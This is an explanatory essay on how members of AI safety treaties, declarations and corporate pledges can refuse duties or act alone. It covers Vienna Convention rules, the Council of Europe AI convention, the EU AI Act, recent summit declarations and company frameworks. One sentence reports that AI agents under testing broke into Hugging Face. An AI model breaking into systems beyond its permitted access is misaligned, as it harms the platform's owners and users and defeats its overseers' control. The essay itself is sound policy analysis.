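# Opt-out and independent-action clauses in multilateral AI safety agreements

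## What can a member refuse, and when can it act alone?

An opt-out clause lets a member stay in an agreement while refusing one of its duties or decisions. An independent-action clause lets a member decide alone what it will do. Both can appear wherever several governments or companies take on a joint commitment, meaning a duty or decision that applies to all members of an agreement. Negotiators of AI safety agreements must therefore decide, as drafters of alliances and arms control treaties did, how much of the commitment each member may refuse and what it may do without asking the rest.

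In a hypothetical treaty, ten states agree that none of them will permit an AI training run above a set size without joint approval. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and one common measure of its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Under the treaty, each state owes the others a legal duty to stop its companies and agencies from starting a larger run until the ten approve it.

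Where the pact's own text is silent, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies the rules. It dates from 1969 and came into force in 1980; the full text is in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980). It has 119 parties, according to the count attached to a copy of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Much of it also applies to states outside the Convention because it writes down customary law that binds them anyway, as the database entry LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* notes. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Domestic law is no excuse (Article 27), so a government still breaks the pact if its parliament legalises bigger training runs than the pact allows. A member that wants a way out must find an exception to this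 duty in either the pact or the Convention.

### The ways out, from the front door to the back

A state can decline to join. A treaty creates no duties for a non-party without its consent (Article 34), so an eleventh state with its own data centres may train whatever it likes. Ratification is the act by which a state gives its final consent. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join (Article 18). Licensing a run at ten times the limit before ratifying would plausibly be such an act. It is less clear whether licensing one slightly over the limit would be.

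A state that accepts most of the pact can join with a reservation, a statement made on joining that excludes or changes the effect of some provision for that state. Suppose one of the ten states declares that runs by its defence ministry need no joint approval. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this unless the pact prohibits reservations, permits only certain others, or the reservation is incompatible with the pact's object and purpose. Exempting every run would surely be incompatible. Exempting only military runs is harder to judge, and the answer probably depends on whether the ten wrote the pact mainly out of fear of commercial laboratories or of each other's armies.

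A statement that a state makes when joining a treaty can be a reservation whatever the state calls it. States often declare how they understand a term in the treaty. The *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), by the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, treats such a declaration as a clarification if it leaves the treaty's terms as they are, and as a reservation if it varies or excludes them. So a government that joins a pact "on the understanding that" further training of an existing model does not count may be clarifying the pact or making a reservation, depending on whether the pact's definition covers such training.

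The other nine states then respond to the reservation. Under the ordinary rule in Article 20, the reserving state becomes a party once one other state accepts, and twelve months of silence generally counts as acceptance. A state that objects still has a treaty with the reserving state unless it definitely declares otherwise. However, every party must accept the reservation if the limited number of negotiating states and the treaty's purpose show that each consented only because the whole treaty would apply among all of them. This stricter rule seems very likely to cover an agreement among ten states to cap each other's training runs.

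Under Article 21, a reservation also changes the provision to the same extent for the other party in its dealings with the reserving state, so a member that exempts its own army's training runs can no longer object to military runs by members that accepted the reservation. This is a real disadvantage in a treaty that works through pairs of states, such as one on extradition. It matters little here, because a state cannot carry out a training run in relation to only one other state. A second member that started a military run would still break its promise to the other eight members, though not to the reserving state.

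A state can make a reservation only when it joins the pact, but the ten members may later decide, for example, to halve the permitted run size because new methods get more out of each operation. If they do this by amending the pact, Article 40 protects any member that dislikes the change, since an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. If seven accept, the lower limit applies among those seven, while the old limit still applies in all dealings with the other three, which can go on licensing runs that the seven have given up.

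Amending a treaty takes time, so a pact on a fast-moving technology might well let a council of members change the limit. The Convention has no voting rule for such a council, so the pact has to supply one, and that rule determines whether members need an opt-out clause. Under unanimity, every member must vote in favour. Under consensus, a decision passes only if no member objects, so a doubtful member can let it through by staying silent. In both cases, a member that dislikes the lower limit can block it for all ten and needs no opt-out. Under majority voting, the others can outvote that member, so it needs an opt-out clause to protect itself. One form is the objection procedure, under which a majority decision binds every member except those that object within a set time, perhaps ninety days. A state that does nothing is therefore bound by the council's decision, whereas under Article 40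 it would not be bound by an amendment.

Approving individual runs works differently, and this is easy to miss. There the pact prohibits the run until the members agree, so under unanimity one refusal keeps a prohibition in place, whereas one refusal to lower the limit keeps a permission in place. An opt-out from the council's refusals would let a member go ahead with the very run that the others had turned down. Not much of the pact would survive that. (The Convention does let an international conference adopt a treaty's text by two-thirds of the states present and voting, under Article 9. The outvoted third loses little, since no state comes under the treaty until it separately consents.)

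An escape clause lets a member suspend a duty for a time, usually only if it meets conditions or accepts some burden in return. A member might want six months' relief from the approval rule because a rival outside the pact has announced a large model. Without an escape clause, it needs the consent of all the parties (Article 57). The Commission's commentary, in the UN conference documents, refers to a party in "temporary difficulties" with its obligations. Two members cannot easily release each other either. Article 58 lets some of the parties suspend a treaty among themselves only if the others keep their rights and the treaty's purpose does not suffer, and the cap protects the other eight members. During a suspension, the parties must also refrain from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption (Article 72). This is awkward for a training cap because a model trained during the suspension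 still exists after it ends.

A security exception takes some conduct outside the duty. It might provide that nothing in the pact prevents a member from taking measures necessary for its national security. The Vienna Convention contains no general exception of this kind, so the ten would have to write one. According to *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, the drafters of the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention did so. If a member may take measures that "it considers" necessary, the exception is a self-judging clause, which means the member invoking it decides whether its conditions are met. In the training pact, such a clause would let any of the ten approve its own largest runs, because a government can easily present advanced AI as a security matter. The others could still accuse it of bad faith, but that is hard to prove.

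Finally, a member can leave. If the pact has a withdrawal clause, the member can withdraw on that clause's terms (Article 54), which usually include a notice period between announcing the withdrawal and being free of the treaty's duties. A member can also leave at any time if all the parties consent. If the pact has no provision on leaving, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the member must give at least twelve months' notice.

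That default was contested. The Commission's commentary records that some jurists thought a treaty with no exit clause allowed exit only with every party's consent, while others were ready to imply a right to leave some types of treaty. At the Geneva conference on the law of the sea, delegates rejected an exit clause for the conventions that codified existing law, by 32 votes to 12, and then one for a fishing convention, by 25 to 6 with 35 abstentions. The debate doesn't clearly show what the delegates intended, since some thought exit inconsistent with such treaties and others thought a right to leave existed anyway. Within the Commission, some members wanted to read an exit right into alliances and similar treaties. The majority preferred to look at all the circumstances, and the Commission's 1966 draft mentions only the parties' intention. The final Convention adds the "nature of the treaty"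 as a separate ground. A member of a training pact with no exit clause could therefore argue that the pact resembles an alliance, and the others could answer that states do not intend free exit from a cap that works only if everyone keeps to it.

The Commission chose twelve months to give the remaining parties adequate protection, having found six-month periods mostly in treaties that come up for renewal. The right period for AI agreements is still unsettled. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines a treaty that caps training computation and suggests four months.

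Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a member that withdraws must leave the whole treaty, not just one article (Article 44). It can take back its notice at any time before the withdrawal takes effect (Article 68), and it must meet all its obligations until then. The treaty does not lapse because its membership shrinks (Article 55), so if six of the ten members leave, the other four are still bound to each other by the cap.

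### Breach and changed circumstances

The Convention also lets members suspend or end a treaty on grounds that do not depend on an exit clause. Suppose one member secretly lets a company train a model at five times the limit. That is a material breach, which Article 60 defines as violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, or repudiating the treaty in a way the Convention does not sanction. The other nine members, if unanimous, may suspend or end the pact, either with the violator alone or among everyone. A member specially affected by the breach may suspend the pact between itself and the violator. Any innocent member may also suspend its own duties if the treaty is one in which a material breach by one party radically changes every party's position.

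A mutual cap on training probably falls under that last rule, so one real violation could free nine other states to start large runs of their own, which the pact was meant to prevent. The Commission worried instead that a state might allege a trivial or even fictitious breach to escape a treaty it now finds embarrassing. Its review of past practice found many cases in which the denouncing state had decided to leave for other reasons and used the violation as a pretext. The requirement that the breach be material partly addresses this.

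A state can invoke Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the duties still to be performed. It cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. Finke thinks one likely AI case would be a non-party gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. That might well satisfy the other conditions, but the parties probably could not call it unforeseen. Anyone negotiating a training cap would discuss early on whether outsiders could catch up, and the more thoroughly the ten members discuss it, the weaker this ground for leaving becomes. If they want such a change to justify leaving, they should write it into the withdrawal clause.

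### What "acting alone" can mean

People use "independent action" for at least three things that have little to do with each other legally. In the mildest sense, each member chooses its own contribution. The pact would require every state to set and publish a limit, but would not impose a common one. Framework conventions, which begin with loose duties and leave the detail to later protocols, often come close to this. According to Villalobos and Maas, a number of them require parties only to take "measures" or develop policies towards the treaty's aims. A state that sets itself a generous limit does not breach the pact, so it does not need an opt-out.

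A member can also usually adopt stricter rules than the pact requires without breaching it. General duties in framework conventions tend to set a minimum but no explicit maximum, so a member of the training pact that demands a licence for runs half the permitted size is still complying. Under Article 41, several members can agree on a lower limit among themselves if the pact does not prohibit it and the others keep their rights. A conflict would arise only if the stricter rule took away something the pact also promised members, such as access to each other's computing centres. Villalobos and Maas worry that some other governments may treat the minimum as all they need to do.

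Acting against a suspected violator differs from refusing an obligation because it directly targets another member. Article 60 lets members stop performing their own obligations under the treaty. The Commission's commentary also recognises a right to take non-forcible reprisals, which may affect the violator's rights under the treaty. For instance, members could withhold research results that the treaty obliges them to share with it. Neither gives a member authority to attack or sabotage a data centre.

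Both also require an actual violation, not just a suspicion of one. A state that wants to suspend the treaty for breach must notify the others of its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections (Article 65). If someone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. After twelve months without one, either side can start conciliation, and the conciliators have another twelve months to produce a non-binding report. By comparison, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to figures Finke cites. The procedure is looser than this timetable, though, because a state that has already stopped performing its obligations can still give notice in reply to another party's complaint.

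### Texts that create no duty

All of this assumes that the ten states made a treaty. They could instead issue a political declaration, a joint statement that creates no legal duty, that they intend not to permit large runs without consulting each other. The declaration would need no exit clause, because there would be nothing to suspend or withdraw from. A government that changed its mind could stop complying, and any consequences would be political.

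A document's title does not show whether it is legally binding. The International Law Commission listed "declaration" among the names that treaties carry, alongside "charter" and "pact". The Commission is now drafting conclusions on non-legally binding agreements, and the chair of its drafting committee presented the first five in June 2026. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) explains that a text's status depends on whether the participants intended it to bind them in law. A statement in the text that it is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not. The committee did not make such a statement conclusive because other provisions can contradict it. One example raised was a text with both a non-binding clause and a procedure for settling disputes. Ten governments that want the freedom of a non-binding declaration should therefore leave out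 provisions typical of treaties.

A promise among ten AI companies falls outside both sets of rules. The Vienna Convention applies to treaties between states, and according to Fife, the drafting committee deliberately left private entities out of its work. Any legal force a company pledge has must come from elsewhere, such as a contract or national regulation.

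## What do today's AI agreements between governments let members refuse?

The first treaty written specifically about AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 European states separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties have broad duties to ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess and reduce the risks. The treaty does not cap training or require approval for new models. It is still the best place to start, because its drafters had to decide which parts of a binding AI treaty a government may refuse.

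### The Council of Europe convention

Most of what members can refuse under the Council of Europe's AI convention is set out in Article 3, which defines its scope. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also "address" the risks from other private activity, but it chooses how. When it signs or ratifies, it declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* records that Norway will apply the obligations to private actors, while Ukraine opted for other measures. A party can change its declaration at any time.

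This is an independent-action clause and not quite an opt-out, because a party that picks other measures still has to do something about companies. In practice the difference could be small, since a government might rely on its companies' voluntary pledges, report that to the conference of the parties, and claim to have complied. Because private companies build most of the leading models, this choice probably matters more for AI safety than anything else in the convention.

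Governments kept even more freedom over their own security work. A party need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, though these must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions. National defence is excluded unconditionally. The security exception omits the phrase "it considers", so it is not a self-judging clause on its face, and another party could argue that a particular policing system has nothing to do with national security. That party would have no court to take the argument to, because Article 29 leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means, including the parties' own conference.

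Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The convention might cover testing that carries this kind of risk, but it probably would not cover a training run that stayed inside the laboratory, however powerful the resulting model.

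The convention gives governments much choice over its scope but permits only one reservation, which is for federal states (Article 34). A federation may limit its obligations to fit the way its constitution divides power, as long as the convention binds its central government (Article 33). The central government must then inform its states or provinces, with a favourable opinion, of the provisions that fall to them, and encourage them to act. The US and Canada, both federations, have signed the convention. If the US ratified with this reservation, American states could probably ignore the provisions that fall within their own powers. The drafters were able to prohibit all other reservations because Article 3 already gives a hesitant government most of what it might have sought through them.

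A party may also go further than the others. Article 22 preserves its right to grant wider protection, and Article 16 requires each party to assess for itself the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It cannot impose its conclusion on other parties, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it (Article 28). A party can denounce the convention at any time without giving reasons, and its withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed (Article 35). This notice period is far shorter than the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months, and slightly shorter than the four months that Finke suggests for a cap on training.

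None of these clauses has yet taken effect, because the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that by September 2026 only the EU had ratified. The EU did so on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the total of five but not towards the three required from member states.

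Signatures have come faster. The Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records 13 by February 2025, and the Council of Europe later listed 20, including the US, the UK, Canada, Japan and Israel. Albania signed in June 2026. No EU country has signed individually, so unless that changes, the three required member states will have to come from a group that includes the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino would meet the requirement. The convention could therefore enter into force without binding any country that builds leading models, apart from those covered by the EU's ratification.

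Portfolio offers two explanations for the delay, drawing on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. Ratification requires parliamentary votes and legal checks that signature does not. Entry into force would also start the work of the conference of the parties, which would interpret the convention and could gradually build shared expectations about how to apply it. Meanwhile, a signatory already gets credit for supporting an AI treaty. Its only interim duty is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, which is hard to breach when the purpose is this general.

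### Inside the EU

The convention has EU countries apply EU rules among themselves (Article 27). The main one is the stricter EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that is law in every member state without national ratification. A government cannot attach a reservation to a regulation, and it could leave the Act only by leaving the EU. However, older protocols to the EU treaties give Denmark and Ireland an opt-out from some of the Act's limits on police use of biometric systems, which identify or classify people by their faces and other bodily features.

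Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act preserves member states' powers over national security and excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" makes this narrower than the convention's exception, since a system sold to both an army and a hospital stays under the Act. The EU also has a court that can review members' national security claims. In 2020 the Court of Justice held, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International over bulk communications data, that invoking national security does not by itself take a measure outside EU law. That ruling concerned duties placed on private telecoms companies, whereas the Act's exclusion applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity, so the court may have less to review.

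The Act also lets one member move before the rest. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds an AI system endangering health, safety or fundamental rights can order its operator to fix it or take it off the market within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system in its own country, and must then notify the European Commission and the other members. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act prohibits. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other members must take appropriate restrictive measures too. If someone objects, the Commission has six months to decide under Article 81, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. It can uphold the measure, which all members must then follow, or order the first country to withdraw it.

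This reverses the usual objection procedure, because one member decides and its decision applies to all members if none of the others objects. The arrangement works because the Commission can make a binding decision when members disagree, which no body could do for the ten states in the hypothetical training pact. It is more limited for the most advanced AI, because only the Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. A national authority alarmed by the model itself has to ask the Commission to act.

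### Declarations, and the governments that stayed out

Apart from these two texts, governments have mostly issued political declarations. A government that dislikes one can decline to sign it, and the largest powers have done so repeatedly.

At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, 61 countries, including Germany, India and China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and the UK did not, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. The US stayed out because it feared regulation, and Vice-President J. D. Vance warned the summit against rules that would hold the technology back and against ideological interference in how AI works. The UK government had nearly the opposite objection, that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The list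 of signatories does not distinguish between these objections.

A year later, at the military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its 20 principles, and China and the US declined, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Around 60 countries, including the US, had endorsed a vaguer text at earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because each wants responsible limits but fears accepting limits that its adversaries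 don't. Attendees also blamed tension between the US and its European allies, so the drop from around 60 to 35 cannot be attributed entirely to the firmer wording.

In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a declaration at the UN General Assembly, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". (Frontier models are the most capable at a given time.) The signatories wanted mandatory testing with outside review and a system for governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, counts 22 countries. The Tribune reports 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU, and The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* also gives 20 countries plus the EU, so Aguirre probably counted leaders as countries.

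Neither the US nor China signed. President Trump told the General Assembly that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports. Several governments on good terms with the signatories also stayed out, including India, Japan, South Korea and the UK. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the UK would act as an "honest broker" and use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a single set of global principles. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister who wanted the UK to sign, suggests another motive in Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. He says the government would want to stay aligned with Washington partly because the UK's AI Security Institute has special access to American models. If he is right, a refusal by the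 country with the leading AI companies can lead others to refuse too, because they want to keep their access to its models. The Tribune's commentary attributes India's absence to a wish to keep its options open, and notes India's long-standing argument that governance must not freeze the gap in capability between rich and poor countries.

### What the Paris Call obliges anyone to do

The newest declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), came out of a meeting on 9 November 2026, where President Macron hosted around 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. Governments and AI companies signed the same text, so its wording has to suit both.

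The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, but only those "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Each government therefore decides what its own companies must comply with, and one that has set no standards has nothing to enforce. The signatories also commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, but they set no deadline for it and no threshold at which anyone must stop. On incidents, they only recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so a government could do nothing about incident reporting and still be consistent with that wording.

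Two promises are more specific. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and policymakers commit to offering whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. An outsider could check in a year whether Canada or Norway had set up such a channel. The promise on evaluations would be harder to check, because whoever holds the findings decides which are sensitive. The companies' promises, which include mechanisms for shutting models down, have qualifications such as "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

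The Call contains no statement that it is non-binding, so its status depends on the test of intention that Fife describes. The text has no provisions on entry into force, disputes or withdrawal, and companies signed it alongside governments. These facts suggest that the signatories did not intend to create duties under international law. Global News treats the Call as non-binding and quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, who does not object to the content but expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

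Published lists of the signatories differ. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. According to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office lists six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. Stanciuc lists the same six.

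Japan clearly does not belong on the list. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, confirmed the next day that it had not joined, as ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) and El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* report. He said it was too early to prejudge any particular approach. Whether the UK signed is less certain. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes the prime minister's part in the meeting but mentions no signature, which a government that had just signed would normally announce. Sierra Leone appears as a signatory only on the Dutch list. Six is therefore the safest count for November, though the Canadian office describes the Call as open to new signatories.

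The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting although his country did not sign the text, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, warned there about loss of control over advanced AI. Neither government lost its place in the discussion by declining the text, so refusal carries very little penalty.

### How one refusal becomes a veto

A government that declines to sign a declaration cannot stop others from signing, but under a consensus rule a single government can block an agreement. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particularly inhumane weapons, decide by consensus. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation said on the podcast Global Dispatches that they have been discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, since 2014.

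The latest round of talks ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a treaty, which they wanted agreed within a year, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. More than 100 states favoured new law, but Russia objected from the first day. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and that talks through the last night did not overcome its resistance. A majority vote would have opened the negotiations, but the conference decides by consensus, and it agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, which may or may not contain legal duties. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* notes that this work also requires consensus, so any party can block the result again.

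Russia raised most of the objections, but other governments had reservations too. The US would not commit to a binding treaty and had proposed taking five years to agree on a mandate, though diplomats said its delegation looked for a text that everyone could accept. РБК-Україна and Antena 3, both relaying The Guardian, listed South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the UK, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Under consensus, a government with doubts can let another block an agreement without declaring how it would have voted, so nobody can say whether the talks would have succeeded if Russia had given way.

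The CCW's rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could have let the others write one and stayed out. But a veto gives Russia influence over what the others do, which an opt-out would not. A protocol with 100 parties could put political pressure on all other states not to have the same weapons, and a state that plans to build them has reason to prevent that.

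When some states block a agreement in the CCW, the majority can negotiate a separate treaty elsewhere. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions did so in 2008 and got the text they wanted, but without the states that had resisted it. The CCW's parties have agreed little in 30 years beyond a 2003 protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions, which is missing from the claim, relayed by Antena 3, that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in that time. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the drawback of staying in the CCW, which is that any deal tends towards the lowest common denominator because every party can block it.

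The same thing can happen in a small group. France, which chairs the G7 in 2026, asked the other members in September and October to form a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that the US would not join the other six in a joint statement and had asked them to wait for its own assessment. A White House official called the plan vague and feared needless bureaucracy. UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that France then published only a summary in its own name. The six could legally have issued their own statement, but a G7 text without the US would have made the split public. France intends to try again in December.

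### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and China stayed out of the September declaration but made their own arrangement the same week. After President Xi's visit to Washington, they announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a session due in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and reports that, because the US was leading, he was not looking to open its work up to China. Neither government committed to limiting anything. The Tribune notes that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what either side would have to tell the other. Until they define an incident, either government can keep one to itself without breaking the arrangement.

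The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This looks like the most substantive point so far, but the Chinese accounts are less specific. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, without mentioning military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a Chinese pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November had its own session.

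The same day, Trump told the regional summit in Shenzhen that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Three days earlier, his government had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed. Each government evidently considers the dialogue compatible with almost anything it does elsewhere.

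### Is refusing to sign the main opt-out?

The record suggests that governments can refuse these declarations by not signing them, without needing an opt-out clause. The US refused all four, from the 2025 Paris summit declaration to the Paris Call. China signed the Paris summit declaration but refused the next three, and the UK stayed out of at least two. Apart from some criticism at home, no government seems to have suffered much for refusing.

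But refusing to sign a non-binding text does not change a government's legal freedom. It avoids the political effects of signing, which gives critics a standard to quote and can imply support for rules that might follow. Kihara's explanation for Japan was openly political in this sense. So was the American objection to a scheme of control, because the September declaration created no such scheme and only asked the UN to consider a body that might one day run one.

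The Council of Europe convention binds only countries that ratify it, and the US and the UK have signed but not ratified. If they ratify, they can choose their own measures for companies and leave out national security. The EU's regulation applies to member states without their signature, so they rely on its security exclusion, and Denmark and Ireland also have country-specific opt-outs. In Geneva, governments that opposed a binding treaty kept negotiations from starting, so there was no agreement to refuse.

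A list of signatories also shows only the governments that refused to sign, and it counts a government that got a duty softened during drafting as a supporter. Comparing early drafts with final texts would show how often this happens. Not signing is the easiest way to avoid a duty to observe, but it may not be the most common. The six governments behind the Paris Call can each decide which safety standards to set and need not ever report an incident to the others, and they did not have to refuse anything to keep that freedom.

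## What do AI companies' joint commitments leave each company free to do?

In May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks from its most advanced models and the thresholds at which it would consider those risks intolerable. According to *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, a government announcement in FE News, each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

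On paper, this pledge is firmer than anything governments promised in their declarations of 2025 and 2026. However, each company sets its own thresholds, taking input from its home government and others "as appropriate". Suppose two companies build equally capable models that could help an amateur break into a bank's computers. One sets its threshold at any real help to an attacker, and the other at attacks that could shut down a national payment system. The first company must hold its model back and the second can release its own, yet both have kept the pledge. Neither needs an opt-out clause, because the independent-action clause lets each company define the pledge's most important term.

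Outsiders can at least check whether a company has published a framework, which the signatories were due to do before the Paris summit of February 2025. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 12 companies with such frameworks. That count is not limited to the 16 original signatories, and more organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). If GovAI's count is complete, at least four of the original 16 have not kept the promise. The commitments are voluntary, so those companies have broken no law.

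There was already reason for doubt when the companies signed. At the UK's Bletchley summit in 2023, four leading developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly, citing Politico, reported that by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

### Refusing the EU's code but keeping the duty

A company that refuses to sign a voluntary commitment may still have a legal duty on the same subject. The clearest case is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole code, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter.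 Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the EU AI Act.

All of these companies have duties under the Act itself. Article 53 requires them to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires them to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Companies that sign the code have a recognised way to show that they comply, while others must use other adequate means. The Commission can fine any of them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused the code but must still comply with the Act, and xAI must find its own way to meet the duties on transparency and copyright.

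Companies also keep their legal duties separate from their voluntary commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets legal requirements, including those of the EU and California. Its older Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach to severe risks and may define a catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI can presumably loosen the parts of the older document that go beyond the law without breaching any legal duty.

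### Clauses that depend on a rival

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has included a provision on competitors since April 2025. When OpenAI announced the change, it wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. The provision works like an escape clause, but the announcement sets no date for restoring the old requirements. The provision is also self-judging, since OpenAI decides what counts as comparable.

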